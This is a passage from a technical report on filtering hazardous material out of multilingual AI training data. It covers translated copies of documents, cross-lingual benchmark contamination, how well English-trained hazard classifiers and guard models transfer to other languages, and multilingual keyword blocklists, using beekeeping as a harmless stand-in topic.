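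### How much web text is translated

Thompson's team made the first large measurement. They started with ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs taken from 32 Common Crawl snapshots dated December 2017 to February 2020. Its builders had converted each sentence to an embedding and paired sentences in different languages whose embeddings were close together. Thompson's team then merged pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if "hello" was paired with Spanish *hola* and with Portuguese *olá*, all three went into one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

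About 9.4% of the English sentences in those snapshots and 17.5% of the French ones had at least one translation. Of the translated sentences, 57% existed in three or more languages. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten languages with the least text.

These figures include human translations. The evidence that machines produced most of the bulk translations is indirect. An automatic quality score fell from 74.5 for sentences that appear in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. The researchers conclude that much of the web in smaller languages is machine-translated, but they could not calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest languages. Common Crawl may also collect too many translations because it follows links from one language version of a page to another.

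A more recent study, *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), audited whole documents in the Yiddish part of mC4, an older multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Of the roughly 144,000 pages labelled as Yiddish, at least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated and another 21.9% were in Hebrew. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources.

It is less clear how much text in larger languages is machine-translated. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus in almost 200 languages. They had speakers of 23 of those languages check samples for "unnatural" text, which includes very obvious machine translation but also keyword lists and boilerplate. The estimates ranged from 0–1% for Catalan to 24–30% for Czech, with Russian at 2–5% and German at 5–13%. One Czech speaker marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another 1%, so these figures depend heavily on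 the reader. They also leave out any translation good enough to pass as ordinary writing.

None of these measurements covers hazardous text. Bulk translation seems to favour light material. Linguists sorted a sample of English sentences by topic for Thompson's team, and conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of those that existed in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. A specialised technical page is therefore probably less likely than a page of boating tips to exist in thirty languages.

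### Corpora translated on purpose

That reassurance doesn't apply to corpora that developers translate themselves. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated a random sample of 155 million high-quality English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. They selected documents by quality, not topic, and note that their source favours factual prose. Any hazardous document in the sample may now exist in 36 more languages. For Maltese, the translated text is 182 times the size of the Maltese part of HPLT 3.0.

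Developers have good reason to use such data, because models trained on it matched the final benchmark score of models trained on native text with about 72% fewer tokens, averaged over five European languages. The researchers caution that the higher quality of the English source might explain the whole gain. OPUS's *transweb-edu v1syn*, another public collection, has 962.5 billion tokens translated from part of FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of educational pages. The developers of *Apertus* added text with matching translations, including proceedings of the European Parliament. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that even without such additions, ordinary multilingual training data contains small amounts of translated text next to the originals.

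If a developer filters the English text before translating it, removing one document prevents all 36 translated copies. The copies are also easy to remove from *MultiSynt/MT* afterwards, because every translation includes the identifier of its source document. But Idahl and colleagues expect their corpus to end up in later web crawls, and a copy reposted on a website may no longer include the identifier.

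InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) reports that the company Hugging Face translated FineWeb2 text from more than 500 languages into English. Such translations could expose a model to English versions of hazardous text that was once available only in another language. But a developer can also run an English hazard filter on the translations and delete both versions of any document it flags.

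### Finding the copies

For ordinary web text without identifiers, a developer can search by meaning instead of by strings:

1. Use a multilingual embedding model to convert every document, including the removed ones, into a list of numbers. Long documents go through in chunks.
2. For each removed document, find the remaining documents with the most similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, **a·b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
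3. Choose a cut-off for the similarity.
4. Remove the documents above it, perhaps after a language model has checked each pair.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used a search like this to find reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The usual string-based methods each caught at most 6.5% of the rewordings. Embeddings found many more but also returned pages that only shared a similar subject. Even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60–85% of matches for programming problems were real duplicates. The researchers therefore had a language model judge the pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates and missed up to 30% of partial matches. They did not test translations, so these error rates are only a rough guide to how well the method would work on them.

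A similarity search for translated copies of removed documents needs different cut-offs for different languages. Thompson's team used LASER, an older embedding model, to measure cosine similarity between test sentences and their machine translations. The average was 0.895 from English to German and 0.827 from English to Japanese, so a single cut-off of 0.85 would catch a typical German copy but miss a typical Japanese one. Human translations scored lower, at 0.867 for German and 0.788 for Japanese, so the search would miss more of them.

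In the beekeeping corpus, the filter removed 1,784 pages and missed 90 non-English pages on the subject. Suppose 40 of the 90 are translations of pages it removed. A search might return 100 pages:

- 36 of the 40 translations
- 14 other foreign-language pages about beekeeping
- 10 pages about wasps
- 40 translations of the pages on spelling bees and honey cake that the filter had removed by mistake

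Removing all 100 pages raises recall from 89.2% to 94.2% and leaves precision at 50%. The 14 pages would be errors in a search for leaked test questions, but removing them is useful here. The last 40 are translations of documents the filter removed by mistake, so the search repeats those mistakes in other languages.

Of the 40 non-English beekeeping pages that remain, four are translations that fell below the cut-off, and the search had no good way to find the other 36. Some of those 36 may be original writing. Others may be translations of the 18 English pages that the filter missed, or of pages that the crawler never collected.

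Embedding the text takes the most computing time. Spiesberger and colleagues processed about 260 gigabytes in two days on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours, with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters. At that rate, the 20 terabytes of FineWeb2 would take about 30,000 chip-hours. The larger translation models behind *MultiSynt/MT* used about 3.1 million chip-hours on an older chip. Searching also takes a lot of computation if the computer compares every pair. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed roughly 34.5 million documents, and checking each of them against 5 billion others would take about 170 quadrillion comparisons. Developers use approximate searches that skip most of these comparisons but miss some matches.

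Checking web addresses first would take less work. Katz and colleagues recognised many translated pages by the Yiddish language code in their addresses. When the filter removes a page, a developer could look for the same address with other language codes.

### Models trained on translated test questions

The closest evidence on how much a model learns from these copies comes from benchmark contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training data.

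In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the questions and answers of three benchmarks into seven languages. They trained two existing models on the translations, one benchmark and one language at a time, then tested them on the English originals. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Language of the added test questions | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science) | MathQA |
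|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 60.8% | 42.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 73.3% | 94.0% |
| Italian | 79.9% | 79.9% | 93.1% |
| French | 79.2% | 74.9% | 95.1% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 56.2% | 86.6% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 46.2% | 81.7% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 66.3% | 84.1% |
| German | 65.3% | 61.2% | 88.2% |

On MMLU, the Spanish questions produced about half the gain of the English ones, and the German questions produced only 4% of it. The German result may be a fluke, since the other model, Qwen1.5 7B, gained 13 points from German. European languages generally helped more than Asian ones.

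A further test suggests that much of the gain came from memorised answers. The researchers replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make a question easier for a model that understands it, and the original Llama's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%. The score of the model trained on Spanish questions fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, apparently because it recognised all the options as correct answers.

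Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment with Arabic and four smaller or similar-sized models. English MMLU scores rose in all four as the researchers added more of the translated questions. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, while Gemma 3 1B rose only from 22.0% to 28.4%, which is close to guessing. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage. Two standard methods for detecting leaked questions, applied in English, mostly failed to show that the models had seen them.

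### Stray copies and poor translations

These experiments show that training on a translation can change answers in English, but they were very unlike training on a web crawl. Yao's team repeated the same test questions 36 times in training, while a stray translation might appear once among billions of documents in a crawl.

Two experiments, both in English, used more realistic amounts of leaked material and got different results. Spiesberger's group estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were rewordings of test questions. Fine-tuning on data with that share of rewordings raised scores on a reasoning benchmark by 10–11 points, even on questions that had no rewording in the data. Idahl and colleagues found 34,969 documents in their English sample that overlapped with benchmarks. They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) with and without these documents and found no consistent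 difference. The results may differ because fine-tuning concentrates training on a small set of texts, while the small model's training spread the overlapping documents among 100 billion tokens. Neither experiment tested stray translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) still calls the leakage of test questions between languages "poorly characterized".

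Bulk translation also produces many copies of a page. In the larger model that Gaber and colleagues trained, a fact in the other language was worth 5.9% of one in the language of the question. At that rate, 36 translations would be worth about two English copies, more than the one the filter removed. At the 0.9% they measured in a small English–Arabic model, 36 translations would be worth about a third of a copy. Both estimates assume that the effects add up and that all 36 languages behave like the few that Gaber's group tested.

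Poor translation might make the copies less useful, but the available evidence suggests that models can still learn a lot from them. Yao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to translate their questions and still saw large gains, although they suspect that bad translations caused the erratic ARC-Challenge results. The gains were largest on MathQA, where most answer options are numbers, which translation usually leaves unchanged. Idahl's group compared Swedish models trained on the output of three translation systems. Human raters had clearly preferred one family of systems in other languages, but the Swedish models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, and the better translations only made them more fluent.

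Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of technical detail because a model can pick the right option with only a rough idea of the subject, while following a procedure requires every step to be correct. If a machine translator turned a beekeeper's smoker, the device that calms the bees, into the German *Raucher*, a person who smokes, a reader would probably notice. A reader would be less likely to notice if it dropped the "not" from "do not open the hive in cold weather". But if different systems make different mistakes, a model trained on many translations might still learn the correct version.

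Some developers may remove such copies without looking for hazards. Thompson and colleagues suggest discarding text that exists in many languages, because its quality is low. This would also remove bulk translations of hazardous pages. But translation systems have improved since those crawls, and developers who now add translated text on purpose have less reason to discard it.

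## How English-trained hazard classifiers perform in other languages

A developer can find a translation of a removed page by comparing the two, but a page first written in German or Hindi may have no English counterpart. To catch such a page, the developer needs a classifier that recognises hazardous text in that language. Most labelled examples of hazardous text are in English, so the easiest method to try is zero-shot classifier transfer, which means using a classifier on a language in which it had no labelled examples.

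No published study appears to test how well an English-trained weapons-hazard filter works in other languages. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers that detect harmful chatbot prompts and classifiers that select good web pages for training.

### Why transfer can work

Most of these classifiers have two parts. An encoder, a language model built to process text rather than generate it, turns a document into an embedding, often a list of 768 numbers. A much smaller network then turns the embedding into a score. In the simplest version, the score is σ(**w·x** + *b*), where **x** is the embedding and training sets **w** and *b*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Embeddings that score exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary between documents classified as hazardous and the rest.

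A multilingual encoder is trained on text in many languages, so it should place a German page about beekeeping near English pages on the same subject, on the same side of the classifier's boundary. The classifier would then flag the German page, even though all its labelled examples were in English.

Classifiers that judge text quality can work surprisingly well in languages they weren't trained on. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* compares a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic with one trained on French. The two ranked French web pages in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Small language models trained on the French pages that each classifier preferred averaged 41.5% on a set of benchmarks with the Nordic classifier and 40.9% with the French one, compared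 with 39.5% without filtering. The 0.6-point gap between the two classifiers is probably noise, because changing a classifier's random seed could move the French results by 0.8 points.

A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less with the French one, at 0.71. The researchers suspect that it learned grammatical patterns from those languages that don't fully hold in French. It was also trained on more examples than the other two, which might explain some of the difference.

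### Why transfer can fail

An encoder trained mainly on English has had little opportunity to learn that the German word *Imker* means *beekeeper*. It may group German pages together because they are in German, and the classifier's boundary then won't usefully separate hazardous German pages from harmless ones. This is a concern for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, whose ModernBERT encoder was trained mostly on English.

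English-trained classifiers also have trouble with other scripts. An encoder processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a vocabulary built from English text has few entries for words in other scripts, so the tokenizer splits those words into small fragments, in the worst case single bytes. The Greek word for beekeeper, μελισσοκόμος, has 12 letters and takes up 24 bytes, so it could become 24 tokens, while the English word might need two or three. The encoder then has to infer the word's meaning from fragments that carry very little meaning on their own. A chunk with a fixed number of tokens also holds much less Greek than English.

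An encoder that handles everyday German may still represent German technical terms poorly. German beekeepers call a queen bee a *Weisel*, a word that rarely appears outside beekeeping. An encoder whose training data rarely included the word may not associate it with bees. This problem is common in hazard classification, because hazardous text is full of specialised terms.

Finally, a classifier can rank pages in a new language correctly but give them all lower scores. The Nordic classifier did this with French, where nine out of ten web pages scored below 0.027. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* reports the same pattern for encyclopaedia-style articles and ordinary web pages. In languages missing from the classifier's training data, both scored lower than they would have otherwise, but the articles still scored higher than the web pages,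 even in Basque, which has no known relatives. The scores improved as the researchers added training languages.

### English-centred and multilingual encoders

XLM-R, released in 2019, is still a common choice for multilingual filters. The main alternative is mmBERT, which Marone, Weller and colleagues introduced in *mmBERT* (2025). It has the same design as ModernBERT but uses a multilingual vocabulary, which accounts for almost two thirds of its 307 million parameters. The table gives the paper's results for the "base" size of each encoder, but the *Deep Ignorance* classifier uses the larger version of ModernBERT.

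| Encoder | Languages in training data | English tasks (GLUE) | Multilingual inference (XNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Mainly English | 87.4 | Not reported |
| XLM-R | 100 | 83.3 | 74.6 |
| mmBERT | 1,833 | 86.3 | 77.1 |

In XNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. Researchers normally fine-tune an encoder on English examples and test it in other languages, which makes XNLI a test of zero-shot transfer. The encoder mmBERT scored 85.9% in English, 79.6% in German, 74.5% in Arabic and 71.1% in Hindi.

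Switching from ModernBERT to mmBERT would therefore reduce a hazard filter's accuracy in English only slightly, at least on general tasks. Switching to XLM-R would reduce it more, and XLM-R can process at most 512 tokens at a time, compared with 8,192 for mmBERT.

The number of languages in an encoder's training data is a poor guide to how well it handles each one. Marone and colleagues added more than 1,700 of mmBERT's languages only in the last 100 billion of its 3 trillion training tokens. They tested the model in two of these languages by having it answer questions about a passage. Adding the languages raised the score in Faroese by 15.4 points, to about 75 out of 100. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, the score rose by 12.1 points but reached only about 30.

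For widely used languages, the choice between XLM-R and mmBERT may matter less than these scores suggest. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers* tested both encoders with two quality classifiers in English and 20 other languages. Language models trained on the selected text averaged 41.1% with XLM-R and 41.4% with mmBERT for one classifier, and 41.5% with XLM-R and 40.9% with mmBERT for the other.

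### How a shift in scores changes recall

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pages in each of three languages, and 100 pages in each set are about beekeeping. The classifier gives every page a raw score, which σ then converts to a number between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the raw scores of each group of pages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

In English, the beekeeping pages average 2 and the other pages −3. In German, both averages are 2.5 lower, at −0.5 and −5.5. In Hindi, they are −1.5 and −4, both lower than in English and closer together.

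If a group of pages has a mean raw score of *μ*, the share above a raw threshold *t* is Φ(*μ* − *t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 0.5 on the final score corresponds to *t* = 0. Recall at that threshold is Φ(2) = 97.7% in English, Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% in German and Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% in Hindi. To match English recall, the developer has to lower *t* to −2.5 for German (a final score of 0.076) and to −3.5 for Hindi (0.029).

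| Language | Threshold | Beekeeping pages removed (of 100) | Other pages removed (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 98 | 135 |
| German | 0.5 | 31 | 0 |
| German | 0.076 | 98 | 135 |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Hindi | 0.029 | 98 | about 30,800 |

The new threshold solves the German problem, because only the level of the scores had changed. In Hindi it restores recall but removes almost a third of the harmless text. No threshold can fix that, because the classifier no longer separates hazardous text from harmless text well. For Hindi, the developer needs a better encoder or better training examples.

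In practice, a developer doesn't know these averages and has to estimate the threshold from labelled pages. With 100 labelled German pages about beekeeping, the developer could catch 98 of them by setting the threshold at the third-lowest score. With only ten pages, the threshold would be a rough guess.

*Deep Ignorance* uses a very low threshold, 0.0105, so hazardous documents in other languages may still exceed it even if they score somewhat lower than English ones. But O'Brien and colleagues chose the threshold for English documents and have not reported how far scores fall in other languages.

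Developers can also avoid labelling by removing a fixed share of each language. The filter above removed 233 English pages, and removing the 233 highest-scoring German pages would give the same result as the corrected threshold. The *Apertus* developers used their toxicity classifiers to remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of the nine languages.

Removing a fixed share of pages in each language corrects for the shift but assumes that unwanted text is equally common in every language. If the German set contained 1,000 beekeeping pages instead of 100, removing 233 pages would miss at least 767 of them. Nobody knows how hazardous text is distributed among languages, so a hazard filter that used fixed shares could have low recall in some languages without the developer noticing.

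Research on quality filtering gives some evidence that the best share of pages to keep varies by language. The usual share is the top 10% in each language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers*, keeping 15% instead raised the average benchmark score from 40.6% to 42.1% for French and from 38.6% to 39.0% for Spanish. For Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20%, partly because training on the smaller selections meant repeating the same pages many times.

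### Tests of safety classifiers

Guard models are classifiers that check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. They are more similar to hazard filters than quality classifiers are, because they look for harmful content. Some tests of guard models report recall by language.

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, tested several guard models on multilingual sets of prompts. On the XSafety set, a guard with no dedicated multilingual support caught about 70% of harmful prompts in English, but between 11% and 24% in six other languages. If a hazard filter's recall fell in the same proportion, it would miss most of the hazardous text in those languages.

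Such a guard may still have a low rate of false alarms. In the beekeeping example, the uncorrected German filter removed no harmless pages because it removed hardly anything. A low rate of false alarms in Hindi, on its own, therefore doesn't show that a filter works in Hindi. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual guards, deals with this by highlighting low rates of false alarms only for models with a recall of at least 0.5.

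### Why technical hazards are a different task

A guard model mostly has to judge what a user intends. To teach this, *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each type of harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. A scientific paper contains no request, so a hazard filter has to judge the paper's subject and how much usable detail it contains. Papers use more specialised vocabulary than most prompts, and an encoder is likely to handle this vocabulary less well in languages other than English.

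Technical hazards are easier in another respect. What counts as offensive depends on the culture, and Joshi's group rewrote some of its examples to suit different regions before translating them. Translations of technical text need less adaptation, because a procedure such as moving a swarm of bees into a new hive is the same everywhere.

Transfer between languages is probably harder for hazard classifiers than the results for quality filtering suggest. Good web pages resemble each other in layout as well as content. The team that ran the Nordic experiment warns that its classifiers may have learned to recognise the formatting of Wikipedia articles or question-and-answer collections, which is similar in every language. A hazard classifier can't rely on layout, because a paper with dangerous details has the same layout as any other paper.

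A quality classifier can also judge a document from a short sample. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used XLM-R to score documents in 20 languages by their first 512 tokens, which they assumed to be representative. In their tests, a model trained on the selected text matched the general-knowledge score of the unfiltered baseline with as little as 15% of the training tokens. But a hazard filter that read only the opening of each document would miss a hazardous passage on the tenth page. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem in English by scoring every chunk of a document.

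Hazard filters also depend more on the very highest scores than quality filters do. A quality filter typically keeps the top 10% of pages, but hazardous pages may be one in several thousand. The correlation of 0.88 between the Nordic and French classifiers covers all the pages, so it is weak evidence that they would agree on the top 0.1%.

In *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*, Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether a filter can recognise a technical subject. They built filters that select text by subject area, as well as filters for translation quality. They report that the subject filters worked beyond English, but they judged them by how well they improved machine translation, which is a much more forgiving test than counting the documents a hazard filter missed.

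### Translating the training examples

The simplest fix is to translate the labelled English examples and train the classifier on all the versions. The best evidence for this comes from the NVIDIA group. Its earlier guard, trained on an English dataset, averaged 64.2 out of 100 across eight multilingual tests. A new guard, trained on the same dataset translated into eight languages, averaged 81.7. With the culturally adapted examples, the average was 82.8, so plain translation produced nearly all of the gain. The new guard was still weak on XSafety, where translation raised the score only from 35.3 to 59.9.

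Developers can translate training data into a selection of languages instead of all of them. Joshi and colleagues found that training on four or more varied languages noticeably improved a guard in languages it had no examples of. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard built on this principle. Its developers sorted languages into clusters, translated the training data only into representatives of the clusters, and tested the guard on other languages, including 11 low-resource ones.

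Translation introduces errors, so Joshi's group translated each example back into English and discarded it if an English guard no longer gave it the same label. They chose Google Translate over language models partly because it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text. A developer who used a language model to translate examples for a hazard filter could run into such refusals, which would remove the most clearly hazardous documents from the training set.

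Test results for this method may be too optimistic, because *CREST* machine-translated its test prompts as well as its training data. German beekeepers use words like *Weisel* for a queen bee, where a machine translation from English might use the plainer *Bienenkönigin*. A classifier trained on translations could therefore do well on translated tests and still miss hazardous pages that Germans wrote themselves.

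### Labelling text in the original language

A developer can avoid this mismatch by having a large multilingual language model label real web pages, then training a small classifier on the labels. O'Brien and colleagues labelled English web pages this way for their hazard classifier. Waldendorf and colleagues extended the approach to other languages, including some that the labelling model does not officially support.

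The labels are likely to be less reliable in languages with very little text. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers* compared its classifier with three large language models on pages in languages outside the 100 largest. The classifier's scores generally correlated with the language models' scores. In two languages, however, one model disagreed with the classifier while the other two agreed with it, which suggests that the one model may be wrong. Checking where several models disagree would help to find such cases.

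A developer with labelled data can train one classifier per language or a single one for all. Messmer and colleagues trained separate classifiers so that the peculiarities of one language would not affect another. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers*, a single multilingual classifier beat separate ones for Spanish and Chinese but not for French (40.6% against 40.9%). The multilingual classifier also had more varied training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling languages. For hazards, pooling has a practical advantage because labelled pages in other languages can help the classifier in a language that has only a few.

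### Translating before classifying

A developer can also leave the English classifier as it is and translate documents into English for it. Doing this for a whole corpus takes a great deal of computing, but it is possible to translate only a sample and use it to train a multilingual classifier:

1. Take a random sample of documents in each language.
2. Translate them into English.
3. Score the translations with the English classifier.
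4. Train a new classifier to predict those scores from the original, untranslated documents.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers* used this method to cover 100 languages besides English. The researchers translated about 5 million documents, or 0.1% of the text in those languages, which took roughly 750 hours of computing on H100 chips. They translated into English because this kept the variety of the original web pages and because the translation models they first tried worked better in that direction. Language models trained on text the new classifiers selected did about as well as models trained on text chosen by a filter built from examples in each language.

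For small language models, a classifier trained only on English scores was nearly as good as one trained on scores in several languages, when both used the same multilingual encoder. The difference appeared with a model of 8 billion parameters on questions about different cultures, where the model scored 59.3% with the English-only classifier and 61.6% with the multilingual one. The researchers suggest trying the method on other kinds of filter, such as toxicity filters, but they did not test this.

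A random sample would contain too few useful examples for a hazard filter. If one page in 10,000 were about beekeeping, 5 million pages would include about 500 such pages, or five per language on average. The developer would have to enrich the sample, for instance by searching for pages whose embeddings resemble those of known beekeeping pages. But that search depends on a multilingual encoder too, so it would tend to miss pages that the encoder places in the wrong part of the embedding space, and those pages are the most useful for training the classifier. Adding some randomly chosen technical pages in each language would reduce this bias, although most of the translated pages would then be harmless.

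## Keyword blocklists across languages

In the two-stage *Deep Ignorance* design, the classifier checks only documents that the English blocklist flags, so a better classifier doesn't help with documents the blocklist misses. The blocklist comes first because ordinary processors can look up strings, while the classifier needs expensive graphics chips. The lookups take so little compute by comparison that O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their compute estimate.

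### How the blocklist limits the whole filter

An escalated document is one that the blocklist passes on to the classifier. The recall of the two stages together is a product:

pipeline recall = blocklist recall × classifier recall on escalated documents

Suppose a blocklist escalates half of the German pages about beekeeping, and the classifier catches 90% of the pages it receives. Pipeline recall is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 50%, because the other half of the pages never reach it. If the blocklist instead had the 98% recall that O'Brien's group measured in English, pipeline recall with the original classifier would be about 88%.

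Testing the classifier alone would hide the problem, because it would score 90% on the pages that reached it even though the filter as a whole misses more than half. *Multilingual Epidemic Event Extraction* describes a similar effect in a system for health news in six languages. One stage picked out articles about outbreaks and the next extracted the disease and place names. Errors carried over from one stage to the next more than the researchers had expected.

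### Why exact matching fails

A blocklist that contains the English word "penicillin" also matches the German *Penicillin*, but not the Spanish *penicilina*. Adding each language's dictionary form solves only part of the problem. The table compares two ways of searching for that form, as a separate word or anywhere in the text.

| Listed form | Form in the text | Separate word | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
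| German *Penicillin* | *Penicillinallergie* (penicillin allergy) | Missed | Found |
| German *Penicillin* | *Penizillin* (variant spelling) | Missed | Missed |
| Polish *penicylina* | *penicylinę* (as the object of a verb) | Missed | Missed |
| Chinese 青霉素 | 对青霉素过敏 (allergic to penicillin) | Missed | Found |
| Chinese 青霉素 | 盘尼西林 (a name imitating the English sound) | Missed | Missed |

Searching anywhere in the text finds compounds and copes with languages written without spaces, but it also finds "bee" in "beer" and "been".

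In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) searched for whole-word matches using lists of offensive words in 200 languages. They dropped 27 languages because their software could not separate words reliably. Some of these, such as Thai, don't put spaces between words. Hindi does, but it was also dropped, perhaps because software can mistake its vowel signs for word breaks.

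Even in English, a keyword blocklist can miss variant spellings. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "in situ hybridisation", which would not match the American spelling "hybridization" unless the list also includes it. Everyday names vary even more. *Traditional knowledge 10 min far from Barcelona*, a study of plant names in one farming district of Catalonia, recorded 779 local names for 287 kinds of plant. Tomatoes had 31 names, many of them for particular varieties.

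Developers can list more word forms or accept partial matches. *Multilingual event extraction for epidemic detection* (Lejeune, Brixtel and colleagues, 2015) uses partial matches to find news about outbreaks. By default, its system accepts a match if the text shares a string of characters covering at least 80% of a listed name. *Penicylina* and *penicylinę* share nine of ten letters, so they would match. The system also requires the string to appear at least twice, in prominent parts of the article.

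The table gives recall for outbreak articles. The figures in the last row are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each language on the same articles they tested on.

| Rule | Chinese | English | Greek | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name, once | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Exact name, repeated | 100% | 91% | 92% | 60% | 78% |
| Exact name, repeated in prominent places | 100% | 71% | 93% | 33% | 76% |
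| Partial match, repeated in prominent places | 100% | 89% | 96% | 87% | 90% |

Exact matching causes the largest loss in Polish because a name often has a different ending the second time it appears. The test included only 30 relevant Polish articles, but the drop from 27 articles found to 18 is too large to ignore. Partial matching recovers nearly all of the loss. With the default cut-off of 80%, the system missed 13 of 149 relevant articles across the five languages. Five of these misses came from gaps in the list of names, four from names that weren't repeated, and four from matching errors.

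### Why requiring two terms makes it worse

The *Deep Ignorance* rule requires two listed terms. If a page uses *n* terms on the subject and each has probability *p* of matching the list, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least two matches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The table shows the results for a page with five terms.

| Chance that each term matches | At least one match | At least two matches |
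|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |

The stricter rule barely lowers recall in English, where nearly every term matches, but it cuts recall from 83% to 47% when only 30% of terms match. These figures assume that each term matches independently of the others. On real pages, failures probably cluster, since a page in another script may match no terms.

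A developer could require only one match for non-English text, but this would send more harmless text to the classifier. In Lejeune's Polish test, 39% of the articles with a single exact match were relevant, compared with 50% of those with a repeated match.

### Names that stay the same

Some technical names hardly change between languages. A Polish or Vietnamese paper on honey bees will probably give the Latin name *Apis mellifera*. Penicillin G has the formula C₁₆H₁₈N₂O₄S and the registry number 61-33-6 in every language, although text extraction can garble the small digits in a formula.

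The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist contains some names of this kind. A random sample of 100 of its terms includes *Ixodes ricinus*, a tick, and S100A8, a human gene. But most of the sampled terms are English phrases, and some terms combine a code with an English word. For example, the list has "MOLT-3 cells", a line of human leukaemia cells used in laboratories. Listing only "MOLT-3" would also catch the German term, *MOLT-3-Zellen*.

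Writers for a general audience often leave out Latin species names. Jarić, Courchamp and colleagues (2016), in *Data mining in conservation research using Latin and vernacular species names*, searched the web for 80 animal species, using both their Latin and their English common names. On the websites of five large newspapers, Latin names produced on average only 4% as many results as common names. For pictures, the figure was 85%. Two of the newspapers were *Le Monde* and *Asahi Shimbun*, so counting French and Japanese common names would probably have lowered the 4% figure. Latin names also change when biologists reclassify a species, so a blocklist needs the old names too.

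The study covered animals, and comparable figures for formulas and registry numbers are hard to find. A list limited to names that are the same in every language would probably work much better on research papers than on lecture notes or news. It would still be worth having, because research papers contain much of the detailed knowledge that a hazard filter is meant to remove.

### Building a multilingual list

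Developers can collect many names for a blocklist without knowing the languages. Lejeune's team started from Wikipedia's English list of infectious diseases, followed the links from each disease's article to other language editions, and took the disease's name in each language from the title of the linked article. A developer could do the same for antibiotics, starting with the article on penicillin. Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, stores such names as labels and their synonyms as aliases.

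Coverage falls quickly outside English. *Multilingual enrichment of disease biomedical ontologies* (2020) describes linking two disease vocabularies to Wikidata. Every linked disease had an English label and more than half had a French one, but only about 20% of 8,870 linked entries had a German one. A blocklist needs synonyms as much as labels, and Wikidata had fewer synonyms than Orphanet, one of the two vocabularies, in every language studied except English.

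The gaps are larger in languages with less digital text. *Mining Wikidata for Name Resources for African Languages* (2021) reports a search for names of people, places and organisations in 48 languages that found names in only 28. *BIOPAK Flasher* (2021) describes an outbreak monitor for Pakistan whose developers found no suitable dictionary of disease names in Urdu and wrote one with about 50 entries.

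Machine translation can fill some gaps at little cost. According to the 2020 disease study, translating all of Orphanet's English labels with Google's service costs about $16. But a translated label is normally a dictionary form, so it still needs partial matching or a list of endings. The translation may also be a word that local writers don't use.

In *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria* (Kolawole, Quigley and colleagues, 2026), a native speaker translated 115 of an outbreak monitor's 435 search terms into Nigerian Pidgin, and the team checked the translations against wording in BBC Pidgin articles and Nigerian social media. Many medical words stayed in English because Pidgin speakers use the English words.

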